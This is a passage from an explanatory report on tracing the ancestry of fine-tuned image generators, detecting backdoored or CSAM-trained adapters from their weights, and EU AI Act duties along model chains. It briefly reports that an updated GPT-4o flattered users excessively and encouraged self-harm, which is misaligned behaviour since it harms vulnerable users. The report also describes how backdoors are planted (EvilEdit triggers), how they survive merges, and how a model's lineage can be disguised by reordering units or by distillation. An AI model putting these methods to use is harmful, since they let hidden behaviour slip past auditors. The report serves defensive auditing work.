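| Witness Overlap, whole change | 80% | 85% | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| Witness Overlap, strongest patterns | 80% | 90% | 100% | 93.5% |
| MoTHer | 60% | 70% | 18.8% | 74.4% |
| Lower overall weight size means parent | 20% | 50% | 18.8% | 76.9% |

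Guessing would find the base of an image family 20% of the time and the direction 50% of the time. Witness Overlap does much better, but its 80% score for finding bases is four out of only five image families. The families are also less varied than they look, since one user uploaded three of the four Playground descendants.

The correct answers came from uploaders' declarations on Hugging Face, so if a declaration skipped a generation, the test would count a grandchild as a child. The image families also had no declared chains of successive fine-tunes. The researchers did test such chains on language models. They fine-tuned each of five base models three times in succession, and the software put the steps in the right order every time.

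A separate test measured how well parent-child pairs of image models could be distinguished from sibling pairs. Comparing the whole change in weights was correct about 80% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of pair. Comparing only the strongest patterns was correct 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Auditors therefore have weaker evidence for the exact family tree than for which base model a family came from.

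Errors also build up over a long chain. If each direction is right 90% of the time and mistakes are independent, all three directions in a three-step chain will be right about 73% of the time.

### Telling a parent from a grandparent

In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the question is whether one particular model is the parent of another. The method looks at how the models respond to pictures as well as at their weights. It begins by constructing a third model:

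W₀ + W_parent − W_child

W₀ is the set of weights from which the parent's training began. The constructed model is meant to represent the parent's knowledge that the child lost or altered. If the claimed parent is the real one, the knowledge the child kept and the knowledge it lost should together match the parent's knowledge.

For image generators, the software gives all three models the same 1,000 captioned photographs and records activity near the end of each model's denoiser. Small networks, trained beforehand on known families, turn these recordings into lists of numbers and combine the child's list with the constructed model's. The final score measures how similar that combination is to the parent's list.

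Shang and colleagues fine-tuned 30 versions of Stable Diffusion 2 to make 200 child models, half with DreamBooth and half with LoRA. In the main test, their method identified all the true parent-child relationships and misclassified 2% of the false ones as true. That error rate is low for checking one suspected parent, but a search through 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 200 false matches. On families of language models, the method identified 97% to 99% of true relationships and misclassified 1% to 2% of false ones.

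The score falls with each generation. Among small image classifiers, it was typically 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent, and below about 0.2 for unrelated models. For Stable Diffusion 2, the method could separate a parent from more distant ancestors, with an AUC of 0.99, but it could not clearly separate grandparents from great-grandparents. The researchers suggest that the photographs didn't cover enough of what the parent had learned, and that large models keep most of their original internal representations through fine-tuning. If the second explanation is right, keeping those representations would also help old behaviour survive.

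Shang and colleagues describe a match as necessary for descent. A match therefore doesn't prove that a model descends from its claimed parent, though a mismatch is evidence against the claim.

### Merges, adapters, gaps and disguises

Real checkpoints are often harder to trace than the ones in these main tests. The three studies covered the difficult cases unevenly:

| Case | Horwitz and colleagues | Shang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
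|---|---|---|---|
| Merge of several parents | Vision transformers only | Language models only | Language models only |
| LoRA adapters | Vision transformers only | Stable Diffusion 2 | One image family, judging by the models' names |
| Missing ancestor | Not tested | Grandparent offered as the parent | Not tested |
| Altered weights | Pruning and quantisation, on vision transformers | Noise, pruning and misleading captions, on Stable Diffusion 2 | Noise, pruning and quantisation, on language models |

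MoTHer gives every model except the root exactly one parent, so it can't represent a merge correctly. In a separate experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of three unrelated vision transformers, fine-tuned the results, and correctly identified both parents of every merge. But the similarity scores didn't reflect the parents' equal shares. One set of merges scored 0.976 for one parent and 0.192 for the other. Hobbyists also tend to merge models with the same base, which are much harder to tell apart than unrelated ones.

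Li and colleagues merged language models from the same family. With one witness, their software correctly placed the merged model below the shared base about 96% to 97% of the time. They did not use it to identify the models that were merged.

The arithmetic of averaging suggests a way to do that. If M is the merge and W₀ the common base, then:

M − W₀ = λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + …

Someone with the base and all the source files could calculate each Δ and solve for the shares. For SweetTooth's denoiser, the answer should be close to the published recipe. The calculation would be less reliable if two sources were nearly identical, if one was missing, or if someone had fine-tuned the merge afterwards. It wouldn't suit a merge like Hyphoria, whose author picked different tensors from different models, though comparing the tensors one by one might identify some of their sources. None of the three studies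 tested either approach on image generators.

A folded adapter is easier to detect if the parent is available. Subtracting the parent's weights leaves the adapter's low-rank correction, apart from small rounding errors. In the tests on vision transformers with adapters of varying rank, using the rank gave perfect trees, while ordinary distance gave 78% accuracy. If someone has folded in two adapters, the subtraction gives only their sum. Later full fine-tuning hides the low rank altogether.

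When an ancestor is missing, the software can get the ancestry wrong without any sign of a problem. If B were missing from the invented example, MoTHer would join A directly to C and show a grandparent as a parent. Shang and colleagues' score gives some protection against this error, because a grandparent should score too low to pass as a parent. But it can't identify a deleted checkpoint if nobody kept a copy.

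Modest damage to the weights doesn't hide ancestry well. Shang and colleagues' method still recognised 99% of the Stable Diffusion relationships when 10% of the weights were pruned before fine-tuning. Small amounts of random noise and training on false captions also had little effect. Heavier pruning made the method much less accurate, but removing half of the weights also spoiled the pictures.

A stolen model can be disguised more thoroughly by training a new network to imitate it, which breaks the direct link between the two models' weights. The researchers tested this only with classifiers. When the imitation was 65% accurate, compared with 90% for the original, their method detected 76% of the relationships. They call this almost perfect detection, although it missed about one in four. When the imitation was 49% accurate, the method detected 36%.

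Reordering the hidden units might be an easier way to disguise a model's ancestry. Suppose a tiny network has two units, with incoming weights 2 and 7 and outgoing weights 3 and 5. Swapping the units gives incoming weights 7 and 2 and outgoing weights 5 and 3. The output stays the same, but the two sets of weights are 7.6 apart. MoTHer and Witness Overlap both compare weights position by position, so this could make a close copy look unrelated. An investigator might be able to match the units up again before comparing the models. None of the three studies tested this disguise, and Li and colleagues exclude deliberate tampering from their claims.

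### What ancestry tells an auditor

An auditor can use a recovered family tree to decide which inherited behaviours to test for. If a checkpoint descends from Stable Diffusion 1, the auditor can start with the captions that Webster found to produce copies of training pictures. If an ancestor had a known backdoor, the auditor can try its trigger. If a developer erased a person or style from an ancestor, the auditor can prompt the checkpoint for that person or style by name.

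Each of these is a reason to test a model for its ancestor's behaviour, but none predicts how much of it remains. OpenJourney kept most of its ancestor's copying, but the WatermarkDM trigger mark usually failed its test after 1,000 steps of DreamBooth. Merging removed the backdoor in most of Zhang and colleagues' cases but left it at full strength in two.

The direction of descent also matters when an auditor finds a fault in one model and wants to warn people who use its relatives. A fault that began in the parent may also be in the parent's other children, while one that began in the child probably doesn't affect the parent or siblings. Software that mistakes the child for the parent would send the warning to the wrong people.

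A model with a trustworthy ancestor isn't necessarily safe either. The last person to fine-tune it may have added a backdoor that no ancestor had, and could have done so with a small adapter that left the weights very close to the parent's.

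## Can a weights file be checked for hidden behaviour?

A corrupted list of word positions is easy to find, because software can compare it with the correct list. Backdoors and unadvertised abilities have no such reference, so looking for them requires running the model and inspecting its pictures, or studying its weights and internal activity. Both approaches find some hidden behaviour, but researchers have tested them mainly on separate adapters and on backdoors they planted themselves.

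### Testing by making pictures

The obvious test is to give the model many prompts and look at the results. This works well for common faults, such as cats with the tops of their heads cut off. It works badly when the behaviour needs a rare condition. If one prompt in a million reveals a behaviour, the chance that 10,000 random prompts all miss it is:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.99

The test misses the behaviour 99% of the time. A tester would need about 3 million prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, which would take 35 days for a single checkpoint at one picture per second.

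If none of 10,000 test prompts brings out hidden behaviour, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about one prompt in 3,300 would, as long as the test prompts resemble the ones people will use. This kind of test is helpful for accidental faults but not for backdoors, because an attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary prompts never contain.

Trying every possible trigger is practical only for the simplest triggers, such as single tokens. CLIP's vocabulary has about 49,000 tokens, so making one picture for each would take about 14 hours at one picture per second. Doing the same for every ordered pair of tokens, of which there are about 2.4 billion, would take about 77 years.

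Some backdoors also depend on the rest of the prompt. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, includes backdoors that replace dogs with cats. A tester who tried the trigger in a prompt without a dog would probably see nothing odd. When the prompt contained both the trigger and a dog, a backdoor planted with the EvilEdit method produced a cat in 61% of pictures according to GPT-4o and 37% according to an image classifier. Even with the right prompt, a tester who made only one picture could therefore miss the backdoor.

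The tester also has to recognise the behaviour. If the model outputs a near copy of a private photograph, a tester who has never seen the original can't tell from the image that it is a copy.

For some content, this kind of test is illegal. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation without Generation* that trying to generate child sexual abuse material is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the purpose and whether or not the attempt succeeds. A site there that suspects an adapter was made for this can't legally test it by trying to generate the material.

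Sites can't rely on uploaders' descriptions either. A study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), collected the metadata of 63,288 image adapters from one large site. Only 21% came with a detailed training record. Another 45% listed little more than the base model, the number of training steps and one trigger word.

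The researchers searched the detailed records for signs of backdoors. They found that 22 of 13,224 adapters combined a rare trigger word with extra pictures meant to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. These may not be backdoors, since the standard DreamBooth recipe has both features. An attacker can also edit the record before uploading the file.

### Reading the leading direction of an adapter

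The 2026 studies by Suriyakumar and colleagues and by Africa and colleagues both classify adapters without generating images. In each, researchers start with adapters whose training subjects they know, turn each adapter into a list of numbers, and train a simple classifier on the lists. The classifier then predicts what a new adapter was trained on.

Africa and colleagues take the numbers directly from the weights. They split the adapter's correction to each matrix into the same simple parts that the filter for memorised pictures uses, each with an input pattern v, an output pattern u and a strength σ. They keep only the output pattern of the strongest part. Doing this for 16 cross-attention matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.5 gives 12,480 numbers per adapter. The method never runs the image model, so an ordinary processor is enough.

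The reasoning is easiest to follow for an adapter whose correction has only one part:

BA = σuvᵀ

The input pattern v determines what activates the adapter, and the output pattern u is what the adapter adds to the signal that becomes the picture. Changing the trigger word changes v, and changing the adapter's strength changes σ, but u stays the same as long as the adapter still makes the model produce the same subject. Real adapters have several parts, but the strongest one carried most of the information. Using the top three instead of the top one raised the AUC (a ranking score where guessing gives 0.5) only from 0.979 to 0.985.

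Africa and colleagues trained 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without using illegal material. Each adapter was trained on a harmless subject from one of seven categories, such as birds, textures or faces. The classifier's average AUC for separating one category from the rest was 0.976. In the test most relevant to child safety, it classified 300 adapters by whether their training faces were of adults, youths or children, and scored 0.993.

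The check worked less well when the adapter learned the age only in connection with a rare trigger word, with an AUC of 0.83 on average and 0.96 for children. The paper compares the 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for an AUC is 0.5 even with three classes, so the result is less impressive than the paper suggests.

The 0.976 score may also be too high for adapters made by strangers. Each category of pictures came from its own collections, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the collection instead of the subject. The researchers checked this with birds, which appeared in two collections. A detector trained on birds from one collection scored 0.77 or 0.85 on birds from the other, depending on which collection it trained on, compared with 0.957 when it trained on both.

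The age test avoids that problem because all the faces came from one collection, but it doesn't show how well the detector works on pictures of people from other sources. The researchers also tried the detector on 100 other adapters trained on people, and it made no confident prediction for any of them. They count this as a success because the adapters had no age label and a detector shouldn't make a confident prediction when the age is unknown. But people's ages are usually visible in pictures. Unless each adapter was trained on people of different ages, a good age detector should have confidently predicted "adult" for at least some of them.

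Age is also only a proxy for the method's real target, sexual content involving children. An adapter trained on a family's holiday photographs could include children's faces and still be legal. The study doesn't show that the method would recognise the sexual content, and the researchers say they can't guarantee that it would.

### Measuring responses to random inputs

Suriyakumar and colleagues attach the adapter to its base model and run the model on random noise without a prompt. They record the activity in a few chosen layers over 30 denoising steps, then average it over the steps and many noise samples. This average is the adapter's signature. The image decoder never runs, so no picture appears.

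This takes much more computation than reading the weights. With 512 noise samples, the denoiser runs about as many times as it would to make 512 pictures. The researchers chose not to adjust the inputs to get clearer responses, because doing so might lead to inputs that would produce illegal pictures, and a court might treat the search as an intent to generate them.

The researchers also showed why a simpler classifier, trained on the raw weights, could fail. Among SDXL adapters from Civitai, those for adult content typically had a rank of 64 and the others a rank of 32, and the adult-content adapters were trained at higher learning rates. The classifier could therefore do well by relying on the size of the weight change. When the researchers rescaled every layer's change to the same size, its AUC fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the AUC of the method based on responses to noise rose from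 0.924 to 0.943.

The main test used adapters made to produce child sexual abuse material. Authorised organisations held these adapters throughout, and the researchers neither possessed them nor generated anything illegal. The comparison group was about 1,000 harmless and adult adapters from Civitai. The classifier recognised every illegal adapter:

| Base model | Illegal adapters tested | Illegal adapters recognised | Miss rate that the sample can't rule out | Harmless adapters misclassified |
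|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | 15% | under 1% |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | 8% | under 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | 4% | 4.21% |

The fourth column shows how much a perfect score depends on sample size. A classifier that misses 15% of illegal adapters still has about a 5% chance of recognising all 18 in a sample of 18.

For FLUX, the researchers used only four noise samples per adapter, because of limited computing power and strict security around the files. The small number of samples may explain some of the extra false alarms. The classifier also labelled 2% to 4% of the adult adapters as illegal. Some of those labels may be correct, since nobody knows exactly what the adapters' makers trained them on.

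The illegal adapters came from a different source than the others, which could have made the test easier. If their makers shared training habits or favourite base checkpoints, the classifier may have detected those. Rescaling the weights rules out one such shortcut, but not others. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe their result as evidence that the groups can be separated in this data, not that detection would be near-perfect in practice.

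Their definition of a harmful adapter is also narrow, covering only adapters trained directly on harmful pictures. Kim and colleagues' shoe adapter would count as harmless, even though most of the pictures made with it were harmful.

### A hundred harmful adapters among 100,000

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when harmful adapters are rare. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 adapters and 100 of them are harmful (the studies don't measure the real proportion). A classifier that flags all 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 produces 999 false alarms, so about one flag in eleven is correct.

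The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| Harmless adapters misclassified | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.21% (the rate measured on FLUX.1-dev) | 100 | 4,206 | 2.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Researchers would need a larger study to show that a classifier wrongly flags at most 0.1% of harmless adapters. To be 95% confident, they would have to test it on about 3,000 harmless adapters and find no errors.

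A site could still use the 1% classifier to choose which adapters to review first, because checking 1,099 is far less work than checking 100,000. But if reviewers suspect an adapter was made to produce child abuse material, they can't confirm it by generating images, so they need other evidence, such as the uploader's history. Deleting all 1,099 automatically would remove the work of hundreds of people who had done nothing wrong.

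A second test can help if it makes different mistakes. If its errors were independent of the first test's and it also had a 1% false-alarm rate, only about 10 of the 999 false flags would remain. Africa and colleagues found that their method and the noise method capture partly different information. On 860 adapters, the two scored 0.975 and 0.986 separately and up to 0.995 together. Because the information differs only partly, the real reduction in false flags would be smaller than if the errors were independent.

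### Detectors for backdoors

Most backdoor detectors for image models check prompts rather than weights files. *T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early example, uses attention maps, which show the parts of the picture that each word affects. In an ordinary prompt, "dog" and "beach" have different maps. The researchers noticed that a trigger word made the maps of all the other words look like its own, so the detector measures how similar the maps are.

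The detection method was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two kinds of backdoor, using 3,000 triggered prompts and 3,000 harmless ones. The better version had an F1 score of 88.9%, a measure that combines the share of triggered prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. For one kind of backdoor, VillanDiffusion, it caught 95% of triggered prompts, but about one flag in five was wrong. In everyday use, where hardly any prompts contain a trigger, most flags would probably be wrong.

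Once the software has flagged a prompt, it can look for the trigger by repeatedly halving the prompt and keeping the half that still produces the same picture. Wang and colleagues then treated the trigger as a concept to erase. Refact, an editing method that changes the text encoder, lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 1%. UCE, the erasure method that withstood fine-tuning best in the celebrity experiment, lowered it only to 20% and spoiled the pictures. An owner may therefore be able to repair a backdoored model this way, but only after someone has used the trigger.

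Similar attention maps are a sign of some backdoors, but not all. Lin and colleagues saw them with a backdoor that always draws the same picture, but not with EvilEdit, which changes one object, such as a dog, and leaves the rest of the scene alone. EvilEdit planted its backdoor in 17 seconds and needed no training pictures. In *BackdoorDM*'s tests, the available defences had only limited success against backdoors that draw a fixed picture.

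Three detectors from 2026 look for other signs:

- Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, compare what the prompt asked for with what the picture shows. They observed that newer backdoors consistently change one part of the picture while everything else varies, so detectors that look for near-identical pictures can miss them. Their method doesn't need access to the weights.
- *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's response to changes in the strength of its cross-attention. It needs the weights and a small set of harmless prompts.
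- *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes software that learns how denoising normally proceeds and flags prompts that depart from this. It then swaps words for others with little meaning to find the trigger.

These detectors can protect a company that runs a downloaded model for its customers, because they can check each prompt as it arrives. They are less useful to someone deciding whether to download a file, because that person doesn't know which prompts would trigger any hidden behaviour.

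*TokenScanner* (2026) addresses that second problem for LoRA adapters. The scanner checks every token in the tokeniser's vocabulary without generating images, and reports whether the adapter has a backdoor and which tokens are most likely to be triggers. It doesn't need examples of backdoored adapters. According to the paper, methods for checking files for word triggers remain underexplored, and earlier file checkers mainly looked for triggers in the starting noise.

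A short list of suspicious tokens would make testing by generating images practical again, since a tester can try twenty words in a few minutes. Scanning single tokens may still miss a trigger that works only as a phrase. Many legitimate adapters also have a rare word that changes the image dramatically, so the tester would probably still have to compare the list with the trigger words on the model card.

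### What a comparison with the parent leaves out

A fine-tuned model is easier to check when its parent is available, because subtracting the parent's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan (*Watch the Weights*, 2025) used this difference to find backdoors in language models. They split it into parts, kept the 20 strongest output patterns from each matrix they examined, and measured how closely the model's activity matched those patterns as it ran. Prompts containing a backdoor trigger gave unusual values.

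Across nine sets of backdoored models, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered responses, with under 1% false alarms. When Zhong and Raghunathan used the model's own weights without subtracting the parent's, detection ranged from perfect to close to random guessing, depending on the model. Having the parent's weights can therefore make detection much more reliable, though image generators may behave differently.

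In a chain of models, the same subtraction can hide the problem. Take the two-weight example again, in which the second weight responds to a rare trigger word. Suppose an attacker starts from a clean base with weights (1, 0) and publishes a backdoored model with weights (1, 3). Someone else innocently fine-tunes that model to (2, 3). An auditor who examines the latest model gets a different answer depending on which ancestor they subtract:

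| Latest model (2, 3) minus | Difference | Does the trigger weight show up? |
|---|---|---|
| Its parent, (1, 3) | (1, 0) | No |
| The clean base, (1, 0) | (1, 3) | Yes |

Comparing a weights file with its parent, the model it was fine-tuned from, accurately shows only the changes made in the last round of fine-tuning. A backdoor that was already in the parent is in both files, so it does not appear in the difference between them.

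Comparing pictures has the same weakness. If a parent and child model both reproduce a memorised photograph, an auditor who gives them the same prompt and starting noise will get matching pictures. OpenJourney kept most of the copying that Webster found in Stable Diffusion 1, so an auditor who used Stable Diffusion 1 as the baseline would treat most of those copies as normal.

The auditor can instead subtract the oldest ancestor they trust, if they can identify it and still have a copy. Incomplete records can accidentally help. If a model's page names the famous base model but omits the hobbyist's checkpoint in between, the auditor will subtract the base model, which is the more revealing comparison.

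Comparing with an older version can make a backdoor harder to find, because the difference then contains every change made since. If one of those changes was a long training run on anime drawings, the strongest patterns in the difference will probably reflect the anime style, and a small backdoor may rank far below them. Examining each step separately avoids this, but the auditor then needs every checkpoint in the chain, and people often delete old versions.

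Faults in the base model don't show up in any of these comparisons. Photographs that Stable Diffusion 1.5 memorised in its original training are stored in W₀, so subtracting W₀ removes them from the difference. An auditor could compare Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a base model from another family, but only by behaviour, because the weights of unrelated models don't correspond.

### After an adapter has been folded in

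Neither of the two adapter studies tested checkpoints with an adapter merged into the weights. Suriyakumar and colleagues limit their claims to single adapters and exclude merges, combinations and longer chains. Africa and colleagues say they didn't test stacked adapters or repeated fine-tuning.

In principle, the method that reads the leading direction should still work if the auditor has the exact parent. Subtracting it gives back BA, plus some rounding error. Africa and colleagues prove a limit on how far an error of size ε can turn the leading direction:

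sin(angle) ≤ ε / (g − ε)

Here g is the gap between the strengths of the strongest and second-strongest parts, and ε must be smaller than g. If the strengths are 10 and 4, the gap is 6. An error of size 1 can then turn the direction by at most about 12 degrees, which a classifier could probably tolerate. An error of size 3 raises the limit to 90 degrees, so the proof no longer guarantees anything.

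Ordinary rounding when the file is saved should cause only a small error, but heavy compression may cause a larger one. In the study, compressing an adapter to 4 bits per weight lowered the AUC for age only slightly, from 0.992 to 0.990, but that adapter was a separate file. In a folded checkpoint, the adapter's changes have been added to the parent's weights, so compression rounds the sum. The parent's weights are usually much larger than the changes, so the rounding error could be larger than the changes the auditor is looking for.

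Merging causes a different problem, because another model's changes can take over the leading direction. Let one adapter have strength σ₁ and another σ₂, and let the merge contain a share α of the second. The leading direction still belongs to the first adapter only if:

α < σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

Suppose an adapter for a particular dog has strength 2 and one for a watercolour style has strength 3. An equal merge halves these to 1 and 1.5, so the leading direction describes watercolours, but the model may still draw the dog. In this example, reading the two strongest directions instead of one would reveal the dog adapter.

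The formula assumes that each adapter has only one part and that the two adapters don't overlap. Real adapters have several parts and often overlap, so the threshold is only a rough guide. Africa and colleagues note that these results concern which directions software can identify in the weights and don't establish what the combined model can generate.

The method based on random noise may suit folded checkpoints better, because it doesn't need the subtraction. A model with an adapter attached does the same calculation, apart from rounding, as the same model with that adapter folded in at the same strength, so the two should have nearly the same signature. If the checkpoint has also been through other merges and fine-tuning, those alter the signature too, and the classifier would probably need examples of such checkpoints with known contents. Suriyakumar and colleagues expect the amount of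 computing needed and the shortage of labelled examples to be bigger obstacles for whole models than for adapters.

They also prove that their classifier will be right if it uses enough noise samples, but the proof assumes that a clear margin already separates the signatures of harmful and harmless models. More samples reduce the random error in each signature, but they can't create a margin if merging has removed it.

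## Who is responsible for what a model has inherited?

Suppose a printing company makes posters with a downloaded anime checkpoint, and one poster is a near copy of a stranger's photograph. The base model's developer trained on the photograph. Three hobbyists then fine-tuned or merged the model without knowing it had been trained on that photograph, a website distributed the file, and the company printed the poster. All of them contributed, but none could see the model's whole history. EU law gives most of the duties to the base developer and very few to the people in between.

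### What each party can know and do

The base model's developer knows most about inherited behaviour because it has the training pictures. Before release, it can remove duplicates, leave out illegal material and test the model. After release, it can publish a better version but has no control over existing copies. It can also supply a filter that blocks unwanted pictures, but users can easily switch it off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

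Someone who fine-tunes a model knows which pictures and settings they used. They can compare the parent model with their own version to check whether an erased concept has returned or whether the model has got worse at drawing other things. They usually can't inspect the pictures the parent was trained on.

A person who merges models may know nothing about the models' training, but they have every source file on their computer when they do the merge. Some of those files may later disappear from the web, so this could be the last chance to record exactly what went into the merge.

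A hosting site doesn't have the pictures a model was trained on, but it has thousands of models in one place. It can compare their weights to look for undeclared relationships, and warn people who downloaded models derived from a faulty one. It can also delete a model's page, but this only stops downloads from that site.

The deployer, the company or person who runs the model, often knows the least about its past, but sees the prompts and the pictures and is the only one who can stop a particular picture from reaching anyone. The printing company could have compared its posters with pictures on the web before selling them.

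Any of the many participants can introduce a harmful behaviour, and Casper and colleagues note that having so many also makes it harder to determine who is accountable. Each hobbyist in the example could truthfully blame somebody earlier in the chain.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to go back to the previous version because the model ran on its own servers. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, a language model whose weights it had published and which people were downloading over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

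A downloaded weights file works without an internet connection, so its developer can't switch it off or replace it. Deleting the original page of Stable Diffusion 1.5 did not remove the existing copies.

A developer can still publish a repair, and the owner of a descendant may be able to apply it. If W₀ is the faulty base, W₀′ the repaired one and Wₙ the descendant, the owner can add the repair to their own model:

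repaired descendant = Wₙ + (W₀′ − W₀)

Kim and colleagues' separate safety adapter worked in a similar way, but they tested it after only one round of training by one team. In a long chain, later changes might partly cancel the repair. Each owner would also have to hear about the repair, know which base model they had and decide to act.

A developer can't take back a release, so it makes sense to release the model in stages. Casper and colleagues describe giving a small group access first, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still change the model. The developer could also keep some of the model's layers on its own server, but this works poorly for image generators because the user's computer and the server would have to exchange data at every denoising step.

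### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to write technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

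In guidelines on these rules, the European Commission (2025) treats a model as general-purpose if it can turn text into pictures and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as multiplications). This threshold is a guide, and models on either side of it can be exceptions.

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. If someone uploads their model to a hosting site, the uploader is the provider, not the site. The legal definition also requires a commercial activity, even if the model is free, so a hobbyist who gives away an adapter may not be a provider.

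Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if they significantly change its generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk, the law's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The Commission's practical test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

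The adapters that Hawkins and colleagues studied can take as little as 15 minutes to train on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Suppose the card does 10¹⁴ operations per second, a generous assumption for a home computer:

15 minutes = 900 seconds

900 × 10¹⁴ = 9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

3.3 × 10²² ÷ 9 × 10¹⁶ ≈ 370,000

The adapter's maker would need about 370,000 times as much compute to reach the limit. This would take more than ten years of continuous training on that card.

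Training Stable Diffusion 1 took about 150,000 processor hours, or an estimated 5.4 × 10²² FLOP at the same assumed speed. A third of that is 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, enough to train about 200,000 adapters. The estimated total is below 10²³ FLOP, so Stable Diffusion 1 may not count as general-purpose. If its processors ran twice as fast as assumed, the total would be just above that threshold.

### Many small changes

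Suppose ten people fine-tune a model one after another, each using 10% of the compute that trained the base. Together they have used as much compute as the original developer, and the tenth model may behave very differently from the base. But none of them is a provider under the Commission's test, because each used well below a third of the original compute.

The original developer remains the provider of the base model and must keep its documentation up to date as it develops that model further, but it doesn't have to document changes that other people make. In this example, nobody has to document the ten weight differences added to the base model, W₀.

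Even someone who crosses the limit has duties only for their own modification. They have to describe what they changed and which new training data they used, but not the rest of the model. This is reasonable, since they probably don't have the earlier training data. But if an erased concept returns because of how two people's changes interact, its return may not appear in either person's documentation.

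Compute is also a poor measure of hidden behaviour. A method like EvilEdit can plant a backdoor in seconds, and averaging fourteen strangers' checkpoints uses no training compute.

The Commission could in principle decide that a small modification had changed a model significantly, because the one-third test is only indicative. The law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025), in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, describes the assessment as case by case. In its FAQ, though, the Commission presents crossing the one-third limit as the exceptional circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider, and says it set the limit high so that most people who adapt models would not become providers. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

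A high limit makes sense because if every adapter needed a copyright policy and a training summary, most hobbyists would stop publishing or stop saying where their models came from. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the limit and says it may change its approach as people use more compute. But changing the limit wouldn't solve the problem of the ten fine-tuners unless somebody also counted their modifications together.

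The guidelines cover only the AI Act. Even where the Act imposes no duty, the person in the copied photograph may have a claim against the printing company under copyright or privacy law.

### The open-source exemptions

Providers of open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model. If they are based outside the EU, they don't need a representative there either. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary because, according to the European Commission, publishing weights doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data. The exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

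To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A non-commercial licence, like the one CircleStone Labs uses for Anima, doesn't meet this condition, and neither does one that requires payment above a certain number of users. Developers can forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't discriminate.

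The exemptions for openly published models rest partly on the idea that these models are already transparent. This is only partly true of hidden behaviour, because published weights let other people look for a memorised photograph or a backdoor but don't show whether there is one. Exempt providers can also leave out the information meant for companies that build on their models, though that information would be especially useful when a model has been fine-tuned many times by people who don't know each other.

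### The EU bans on sexual images

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned certain AI systems, of any size, that generate sexual images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) added two prohibitions. One covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

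The Irish law firm William Fry (2026) explains in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* that the ban applies to providers in two cases. Either the system is intended to produce the prohibited material, or the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without significant technical modification" and the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. A system's ability to produce such images isn't enough on its own to make its provider liable. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make the prohibited material, so accidental results aren't a breach.

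It isn't obvious how this applies to a chain of fine-tuned models. Suppose a developer erases nudity from a base model, and a hobbyist fine-tunes it on Pokémon drawings, which partly undoes the erasure, as it did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Somebody else publishes an adapter that reproduces an actress's likeness. A user loads the adapter into the hobbyist's model and makes nude pictures of her.

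The user has clearly broken the ban if they made the pictures on purpose and the rules for deployers apply to them. The adapter's maker is at legal risk if they intended it for such pictures. Hawkins and colleagues found that many makers of celebrity models indicated sexual uses in their tags and descriptions. The Pokémon hobbyist had an innocent purpose and probably didn't know that the model could produce nudity again, though Kim and colleagues' results, public since 2024, make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

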